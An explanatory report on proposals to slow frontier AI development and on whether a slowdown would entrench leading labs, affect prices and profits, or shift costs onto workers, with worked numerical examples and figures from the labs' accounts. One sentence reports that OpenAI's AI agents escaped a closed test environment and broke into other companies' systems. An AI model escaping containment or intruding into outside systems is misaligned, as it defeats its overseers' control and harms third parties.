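# Slowing frontier AI: effects on leading firms, on current technology and on inequality

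## What slowing AI would mean, and the two disputes about who gains

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence concern only the most capable general-purpose systems, which a handful of companies are building. Campaigners made the first prominent proposal in 2023, and no company acted on it. By late 2026 the heads of several of those companies were making proposals too, and members of Congress had drafted bills. Most supporters want a slowdown for safety, so that methods of controlling AI can keep up with its abilities. Much of the opposition is economic. Critics argue that a delay would protect the leading firms and leave society with today's AI and the job losses it causes, while postponing the wealth that better AI might bring. Supporters reply that a delay would let rivals catch up and give workers and governments time to prepare.

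### How companies build frontier models, and which companies do

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest reached so far. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks. Developers build them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,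 explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A halt to training new models does not stop people from using existing ones. Once a model is trained, its developer and customers can run as many copies as their chips allow. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until January at the earliest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company's current models remain available. Businesses can therefore keep adopting existing AI, a process economists call diffusion, throughout a pause in development.

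The line between using a model and developing one is less clear inside the labs, because they use finished models to build the next ones. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI designs and trains its own successors, recursive self-improvement. A rule meant to slow development may have to restrict the use of finished models to build new ones while leaving every other use alone.

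Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest publicly available AI models. They are the leading labs, which economists would call the incumbents. The followers include Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX) in the United States, Mistral in France, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Several followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without buying access from the developer. The leading labs hold their technical leads only briefly. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI*, relays an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the American labs are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. Few firms can afford to compete at the top of this market. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information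 that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

### Five things a rule could restrict

"Slowing AI" can mean imposing a limit at any of five points between when a company decides to train a model and when it brings the model to market. The point chosen determines which firms the limit binds and what ends it.

| What the rule restricts | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What ends it |
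|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Any developer planning a training run above a set number of operations | A fixed term, or until lawmakers revise the number | A date, or a new number |
| Capability level | Any developer whose model would cross a threshold | Indefinitely | Evidence that safeguards suffice for the next level |
| Rate of improvement | Usually only firms at or near the frontier | A set wait after each new model | The wait runs out, then starts again with the next model |
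| Release | A developer with a finished model to sell | As long as testing takes | A passed test or an official approval |
| Entry by licence | Everyone who wants to train above some level, newcomers included | Permanently | For each firm, the grant of a licence |

A compute limit is practical because an inspector can estimate the size of a training run beforehand from the number of chips and the planned duration. But a fixed limit becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed most of those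 models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same figure as the threshold above which developers had to report a model to the government.

Limits on capability more directly target what people fear, and developers can't avoid them by finding a cheaper training method. But someone has to measure capability, ideally before the model is finished, and someone has to decide which safeguards are good enough for the next level of capability. If no developer can ever meet that standard, the limit becomes an indefinite pause.

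Limits on how fast AI improves, usually called pacing, still allow progress. One version is a compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it to develop its successor. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days for itself. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to the level of capability that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the legal waits Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months. Even those totals probably overstate the delay, since a company could continue development with its older models during each wait.

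The pace of AI development is also hard to limit if outsiders cannot observe it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, roughly two months after its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down.

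Rules on release apply at the other end of the process, controlling when customers get a model. The developer may meanwhile keep using it internally, perhaps to train the next one. A release rule on its own could therefore widen the gap between what the labs have and what the public can buy without slowing the frontier much. According to Parekh, Anthropic's voluntary measures include a halt to the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

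Unlike all of these, licensing applies to a firm before it has built anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. The effect of such a scheme depends a good deal on whether lawmakers exempt existing developers (known as grandfathering) or make them apply alongside everyone else.

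### The proposals, from 2023 to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the best-known early proposal in March 2023. Its open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. This was a capability ceiling with a minimum term. The labs carried on. Amodei (2026) still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

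In October 2025 the institute went on to call for a ban, with no fixed term, on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The ban would apply to every developer and last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Because superintelligence is well beyond existing systems, a developer could comply for some time while continuing to improve its models.

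On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. The offer came from the company's in-house Anthropic Institute. Anthropic would join a coordinated pause but did not commit to stopping alone. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

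A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). More than 1,200 people soon signed, including Amodei and Kaplan. They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not say who should have to slow down, or when.

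Amodei's September essay made three more specific proposals: that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee; that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Limiting the rate of progress requires the other companies to take part, and some forms of coordination between competitors also need legal protection, so Amodei requested a narrow antitrust waiver. He said explicitly that training would continue. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him and that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but left the details open. Jensen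 Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement reached with the industry that month, is narrower. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to the December Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord provides for checks on how companies manage safety but does not limit how fast they may advance.

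In November OpenAI proposed a way to measure what a limit would restrict. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's own figures even though they show competitors where it stands. For a text of N fragments, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the fragment that actually came next,

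perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 20 fragments has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both measures, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity. No lab would train a model with a perplexity below the agreed value until the conditions for doing so were met.

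Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the policy on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, objects that a limit that moves in this way amounts to no limit.

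Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures on the same measure, perplexity, and disputing its use as a basis for limits. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining only, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds later. Labs could game it, and a cap on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap would not cover. These objections don't refute the principle of a capability limit, but perplexity seems inadequate unless labs combine it with other measures, which Pachocki's suggestion allowed for.

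Amodei had meanwhile turned his September plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period described above, and capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching gains in safety. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, and testers could block internal training as well as releases. Companies well behind the frontier could keep advancing.

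No bill in Congress had become law by early December. The newsletter Transformer compared the three main ones that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing because it would let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

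### Distribution among firms and distribution among people

One dispute over these proposals is whether a slowdown would entrench the leading labs, meaning that it would lastingly strengthen their ability to keep their market position and profits. A proposal to slow down easily raises suspicion when it comes from a leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Yet a rule that binds only companies at the frontier holds back the leaders, so followers can narrow the gap. The effect largely depends on where a lab's advantage lies. A follower may match a model within months, but chip contracts, paying customers and access to capital are harder to copy, and none of the proposals would take them away from the leaders.

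The other dispute is about how slowing AI would affect people, including workers, shareholders, patients who need better medicine, taxpayers, and those with no stake in the industry. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to create a world of abundance. If he is right, slowing AI would delay these benefits, and sick people would be among those harmed. He also argues that society needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology. Whether most people would gain from waiting depends on how existing AI affects wages in the meantime, what governments do with the time, and who would eventually own the abundance.

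The two disputes overlap, because firms have owners. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI and that a third of American wealth is in those stocks, so a blow to the leading labs would also reduce many households' savings. But a good outcome in one dispute can be a bad outcome in the other. Suppose governments freeze frontier training at today's level for two years and leave the use of existing models alone. A lab nine months behind reaches that level and publishes its model with open weights. The leading lab must now compete with a free model, and the price of that level of AI falls towards the cost of running it. This improves competition, but it also gives an insurer that had kept its claims clerks because AI cost about as much as they did a reason to replace them. Its customers may get slightly lower premiums, but the clerks lose their wages.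 They are worse off under the policy that weakened the leading lab, unless the government has used the two years to tax the insurer's savings or to help them into other work.

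## Whether a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage

Entrenchment is a lasting rise in a leader's ability to keep its market position and profits. A slowdown entrenches a lab only if the lab ends up harder to displace than it would have been without the slowdown. That depends on which firms the slowdown applies to, how fast followers are already catching up, and what the leaders can accumulate while it lasts.

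### Being ahead, being large and being entrenched

A lab can be ahead or large without being entrenched. A rival may release a better model next month. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins, because cheaper rivals hold their prices down. They also cite MySpace, a social network that collapsed rapidly once Facebook entered the market.

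Economists measure market concentration by the leading firm's share of sales, or by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A market split equally among three firms scores about 3,333, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score is the same whether those three firms hold their shares for twenty years or three new firms replace them every year, so a concentrated market may have no entrenched firm. Entrenchment would show up as persistent market power, meaning that a lab could raise its prices, or let its product fall behind, and keep its customers for longer than before.

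Some research on AI and market concentration concerns the firms that use AI rather than the labs that develop it. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) found that between 2010 and 2018, American industries became more concentrated where hiring for AI skills grew most. From 2019 to 2025 that link almost disappeared. In their model, large firms adopt AI first because they can spread the fixed cost over more sales. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win customers back. Concentration in the model starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI, and the researchers put current US adoption at about 18%. A slowdown that left existing models in use would probably not reverse the shift toward smaller firms, though it might delay the cheaper AI that more of them need before they can adopt it.

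### The argument that leaders want to freeze the board

The entrenchment argument became prominent in September 2026, in the days after Amodei called for pacing. In *Freeze the Board*, a post on a political blog, Tursor (2026) asks why the companies winning the race want to stop it just as technology is beginning to threaten the rules that let them win. According to the post, smaller models beat frontier systems at specialised work, and companies can use reinforcement learning to improve models on their own tasks without waiting for a big lab. Researchers are also finding ways to train models on hardware spread across many locations, and governments are building AI infrastructure to avoid depending on American firms. All of these developments reduce the value of building the largest model, which is what the leading labs do best.

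Karpf made a narrower objection three days later. He calls the existing race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, but he argues that the industry, and Amodei in particular, should not be the ones to set the pace.

A month earlier Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared a lull in frontier releases to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. It is also ambiguous, because cars bunch up behind a safety car, and the leader keeps first place but loses most of its lead.

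The argument holds only if the leading labs have an advantage now, competition is on course to erode it, a slowdown would stop or delay that erosion, and the leaders would still be better placed afterwards. Hardly anyone disputes that the labs have an advantage now. The other three conditions depend heavily on the design of the rule, as Amodei himself said in an August exchange on X reported by Fortune (2026), where he wrote that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

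### A follower nine months behind

A simple example shows how much the design of a slowdown matters. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one unit of capability a month, and the follower is 9 units behind. Its lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is nine months. The table gives the position after 24 months under different rules.

| Rule in force for 24 months | Leader gains | Follower gains | Gap at the end | Lag at the end |
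|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 units | 24 units | 9 units | 9 months |
| Cap at the leader's present level | 0 | 9 | None | None |
| Half speed for frontier firms only | 12 | 21 | None | None |
| Half speed for everyone | 12 | 12 | 9 units | 18 months |
| No training by anyone | 0 | 0 | 9 units | 33 months |
| A licence that only the leader can get | 24 | 0 | 33 units | 33 months |

Under the cap, the follower catches up after nine months and stays level with the leader for the remaining fifteen. The 2023 open letter proposed a cap of this kind. If the rule slows only frontier firms, the follower catches up after 18 months, and from then on the rule slows it too. Amodei's November outline for legislation is closer to this second rule.

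If every firm slows to half speed, the gap stays at 9 units, but the leader gains commercially. It has each new level of capability to itself for 18 months instead of 9, much like a patent extension. Within 9 months of the rule's end, the lag shrinks back to 9 months, and the leader keeps only what it bought with the extra profits.

Licensing helps the leader most. If the leader has a licence and the follower cannot get one, the gap grows every month that the leader keeps training. Even if the leader stops, the gap remains for as long as the follower has no licence.

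The example also shows a weakness in the critics' case. Without a rule, the follower never catches up, so a slowdown would not prevent any loss of the leader's advantage. The critics are right only if followers are gaining, as in a case where the follower improves by 1.5 units a month. Left alone, it would draw level in 18 months and be 3 units ahead after 24. Halving everyone's speed for those 24 months would delay the point where they draw level to month 30, giving the leader another year in front.

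Under a cap, this faster follower catches up with the leader in only six months but is then not allowed to overtake it. For the first year and a half, the leader is worse off than it would have been without the cap. After that it is better off, because it is tied for first place instead of behind. A challenger with a better method would have good reason to object to such a cap, even though the cap helped it catch up.

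Tursor's list of threats raises a different difficulty for the critics. A limit on frontier models would not restrict small specialised models or a company's work on its own tasks, so those rivals could keep improving while the labs' largest models did not. The critics' argument is stronger against a broad licence, or against a compute rule strict enough to cover training on scattered hardware.

### How quickly leads disappear

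Among followers, the lag is best measured for developers of open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag was six months under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score than the best model at the earlier date. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

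For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. So followers have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier for more than three years without getting closer to it. The follower in the table is in roughly the same position, and it can catch up only if the frontier slows down.

The lag is longer for some abilities. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber in October, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also suspects that its overall figure understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than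 on public ones and the closed labs do not always release their best models. The weaker private results may be because developers of open models tune them harder to public benchmarks.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far a model's capability falls short of the best available. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated in June that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months before. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Customers who needed the best available model therefore still had to go to Anthropic, although an open model was enough for anyone content with the best of early spring.

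Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fit the critics' case better. They use data from METR, which measures the length of task an AI model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, but the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, and a rule that halved every developer's rate of progress would delay this to about 21 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and small errors in the two growth rates would change these dates a lot. Still, if the trends hold, a slowdown applied to all developers could protect the leaders.

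### Why followers stay close

Goldstein and Salib attribute fast following to the power law relating capability to computing power, under which each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. If the multiple were ten, a developer one step behind would spend a tenth as much as the leader. Better training methods then reduce the cost further. They conclude that a model as good as the world's best, which is enormously expensive to train, can be trained cheaply six months later.

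Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. It estimates about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026. Despite using less than a tenth of the compute, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Under a cap on capability, the permitted level would presumably keep getting cheaper to reach in this way, so more companies could afford it.

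Followers also copy the leaders by studying their published work and by training their own models on the outputs of frontier models, a technique called distillation. Copying may explain why the lag has been so steady, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. Suppose the follower in the example gains half a unit a month from its own research and each month copies an eighteenth of the remaining gap. At 9 units behind, it gains one unit a month, the same as the leader, so the gap stays constant. Under a cap, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes about twelve and a half months to draw level, rather than the nine it would take at a steady one unit a month.

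Unreleased models would hurt such a follower much more. If a rule banned new releases for 24 months but let everyone keep training, the leader would privately gain 24 units. The follower would match the leader's last public model after twelve and a half months, then have nothing left to copy and gain only half a unit a month. When the ban ended, it would be about 18 units behind, twice as far as at the start, even though the public products would have looked equal for nearly a year. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could at least report the widening gap.

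### Turnover at the top

The leads that frontier labs hold over each other are shorter still. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 for first place in November 2025. OpenAI retook the lead in December with GPT-5.2, Google in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI again in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Many of these differences are smaller than the margin of error, so the exact order is uncertain. By mid-June, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index.

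Meta joined the leaders in October with Muse Wonder, which Nick Patience (2026) describes in *Edition 15* of his newsletter as the company's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its April model, Muse Spark, was already less than 3 points behind the best model then available, according to Epoch AI's figures.

With this much turnover, a modest slowdown seems unlikely to secure first place for any one lab. It could more plausibly entrench the leading group, making it harder to join even while its members continue to overtake one another. The same few companies keep exchanging the lead, and the newcomer is one of the richest companies in the world.

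### What leaders could keep afterwards

For entrenchment to outlast a slowdown, the leaders must come out of it with something that followers cannot quickly copy. Scholars disagree about how much of their advantage is like that. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Goldstein and Salib set out to answer, argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. In symbols, if C is the cost of production and a quantity Q is split into Q₁ and Q₂, then

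C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Training frontier models appears to be a natural monopoly. A model costs a great deal to build and little to run for one more customer, so two labs serving the same market pay the large cost twice. Narechania and Sitaraman also point to network effects, in which a lab with more users collects more data, builds a better model and attracts still more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that only the first developer to reach a level of capability bears the large cost. They also think user data matters much less than it did, because reinforcement learning relies on virtual environments that a follower's engineers can build without a large user base. The steady lag of open-weight models supports their argument about cost. If training costs were shutting followers out, the lag should have widened substantially, but it has grown by only about a month in three years.

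But their essay deals only with the market for models. It deliberately sets aside chips, cloud computing and the other markets AI depends on, where critics of the industry see much of the danger. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that incumbents can pick winners and losers through their control of computing infrastructure, training data, models and the channels through which products reach customers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, adds that these companies lock customers into their existing products.

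Chips are the simplest case. If a cap has let the follower draw level, but the leader has spent the two years adding computing power, the leader might improve by 1.5 units a month after the cap ends and the follower by 1. The old 9-unit gap would then return in 18 months. The slowdown may not be the cause, because the leader would have bought chips anyway. A critic has to show that the rule freed money the leader would otherwise have spent on training, or that it discouraged investors from backing the leader's rivals. Either is possible, but a ban on training might equally leave a lab paying for chips it cannot fully use.

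Challengers may find it harder to win customers than to match the leaders' technology. Meta has a frontier model but, as Patience notes, no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it through. A company that has built its software around one lab's model usually switches because another model is better. Under a cap, nobody can offer a better one, so challengers have to compete on price and service while the leaders sign long contracts.

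Price can still be a strong inducement. On September 1, by Mozilla's count, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025, which in their view nobody used for economically valuable work. Patience argues that open-weight models can set the price for the whole market without winning much of it. If so, a lab could keep nearly all its customers through a slowdown but lose much of its profit on each, which would not be entrenchment as defined here.

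### Whether exemptions protect followers

In an August post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to disadvantage frontier companies while "advantaging smaller competitors". But in his September essay, he said that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if he meant that no frontier lab would lose ground to another, while smaller firms gained on all of them. Whether smaller firms would gain depends on how lawmakers distinguish them from frontier labs.

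One method is to exempt companies below a certain size. Amodei gives two Californian bills as examples: SB 53, which is now law, and SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. He says both completely exempted companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost. The threshold was $500 million for SB 53 and lower for SB 1047, and Anthropic objected to the lower figure. The exemption in SB 53 as enacted is not quite complete, because smaller developers of very large models still have some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

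A revenue threshold exempts start-ups from a cost that would take a far larger share of their revenue than of a leader's. If compliance cost $25 million a year, it would take about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue but 5% for a company with revenue of $500 million. But the smaller company has less than a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue, so it would lose the exemption long before it became a serious rival.

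Revenue is also a poor guide to which companies are behind. Meta was a follower until October, but its advertising revenue is far above any such threshold, so a general slowdown with a revenue exemption would have held it back along with the leaders. A new company with billions from investors and few sales could reach the frontier while still exempt. Thresholds based on training cost avoid some of these mistakes, but they miss developers who reach the same capability for less money, as followers do.

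The other method is to set the rule's scope by capability. The tests Anthropic has recommended to the US government are stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, and Amodei's proposed law would apply only at or near the frontier. This exempts followers whatever their size. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "near". Suppose the rule halves the speed of every firm within 3 units of the top. The follower in the example closes the gap from 9 units to 3 in a year, then comes under the rule and gets no closer. If the boundary were six months behind the frontier, the best open-weight models would already be inside it, based on Epoch AI's figure for their average lag.

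Other policies can cancel the effect of an exemption. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips while it seeks an agreement with China. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists export controls among the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates already supported before he called for pacing. Whatever their purpose, the controls also affect the competition. If a pacing law halves the leader's speed and a chip shortage halves the follower's, the gap remains at 9 units and the lag grows to 18 months.

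Exempting followers would also conflict with the purpose of a slowdown. Open-weight models reach the frontier's cyber capabilities about half a year late, and anyone can then download them and remove their safeguards. A rule that restrained only the leaders would delay the spread of a dangerous capability that no model has yet, but only until an exempt follower developed it. To delay it longer, lawmakers would have to restrain the followers too, and a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leaders' advantage.

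## Whether leading labs would profit from slowing down

A leading lab that slows down spends less on research, but it may also sell less, charge less or become less attractive to investors. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether its rivals slow down too, and on what makes them do so.

### Alone, by agreement or by law

A lab that slows down alone has to sell an ageing model while its rivals release better ones. Axios reported that the AI employees who signed the July petition cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no single lab could slow down on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a lab pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

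If the leading labs all slow down by agreement, none of them can use a better model to take customers from the others, and each saves money on research. But each could do better by secretly continuing its own research while the others stop. A developer that refuses to sign the agreement can also catch up with the labs and overtake them. Antitrust law may also forbid the agreement.

A law can add inspections and penalties, which give a lab less reason to fear that its rivals are cheating. It can also bind domestic developers that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. But lawmakers choose the terms, and a law that exempted trailing labs would benefit a leading lab less than one that slowed every competitor equally.

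### A freeze in one lab's accounts

Suppose a lab has revenue of $40 billion a year. It spends $16 billion on serving customers and $30 billion on research, so it loses $6 billion. A freeze on new frontier models cuts its research spending to $5 billion. The table shows one year's accounts under different assumptions.

| Situation | Revenue | Serving customers | Research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
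| The race continues | 40 | 16 | 30 | −6 |
| Everyone freezes and prices hold | 40 | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyone freezes, followers catch up and prices halve | 20 | 16 | 5 | −1 |
| The lab freezes alone and half its customers leave | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Everyone freezes and prices hold, but the lab still owes 15 for research chips | 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Everyone freezes, prices halve and the lab still owes 15 for research chips | 20 | 16 | 20 | −16 |

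The freeze saves 25, which turns a loss of 6 into a profit of 19. If followers reach the permitted level and prices halve, the lab receives half the revenue for the same work and loses 1. It breaks even if prices fall by 47.5%. If it had to match the best open-weight model's September price, which was 60% of the closed leader's, it would still make a profit of 3.

On one year's accounts, the freeze looks better than racing even with a price war, because the lab loses 1 instead of 6. The lab races because it expects research to pay later. Suppose each further year of racing doubled its revenue and serving costs while research stayed at 30. It would make a profit of 18 in the second year and 66 in the third. Including the first year's loss, racing would make 78 over three years, compared with 57 from a freeze with steady prices. If research costs also doubled every year, racing would lose more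 each year.

Later years matter even more to a lab that freezes alone. It makes 7 in the first year despite losing half its customers, because serving fewer people and doing little research lowers its costs. But the remaining customers have the same reason to leave as those who left, and the lab would have to spend heavily to catch up.

### What the labs earn and owe

OpenAI loses far more, relative to its revenue, than the lab in the example. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, as the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Excluding share-based pay, OpenAI's operating costs were $20.9 billion. The freeze in the example cuts the lab's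 total costs by 54%. The same percentage cut would have saved OpenAI about $11.4 billion, just enough to break even.

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss in the quarter, but the loss was only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. The Chinese business outlet 财经网, in *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing purchases and a non-cash charge of $1.96 billion for matching donations. Anthropic reports an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion. Its revenue is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

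Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9.9 billion in the quarter, or 58% of revenue. If half of that went on research and a freeze cut research spending by five-sixths, as in the example, the operating loss would become a profit of about $3.6 billion.

Anthropic may not be able to save that much, because it has signed long contracts. 财经网 puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or more than 22 years of spending on computing and infrastructure. During a freeze, Anthropic would still owe money for its training chips, though it could use them to serve customers if demand for existing models kept growing. Customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But Anthropic released better models during that year, and a freeze would remove that reason to spend more.

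Investors are also paying for growth. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation when it listed its shares in November. That is about a hundred times the annual profit that the freeze calculation implies. Shareholders who bought at that price would probably lose from a long freeze even if it made the company profitable immediately.

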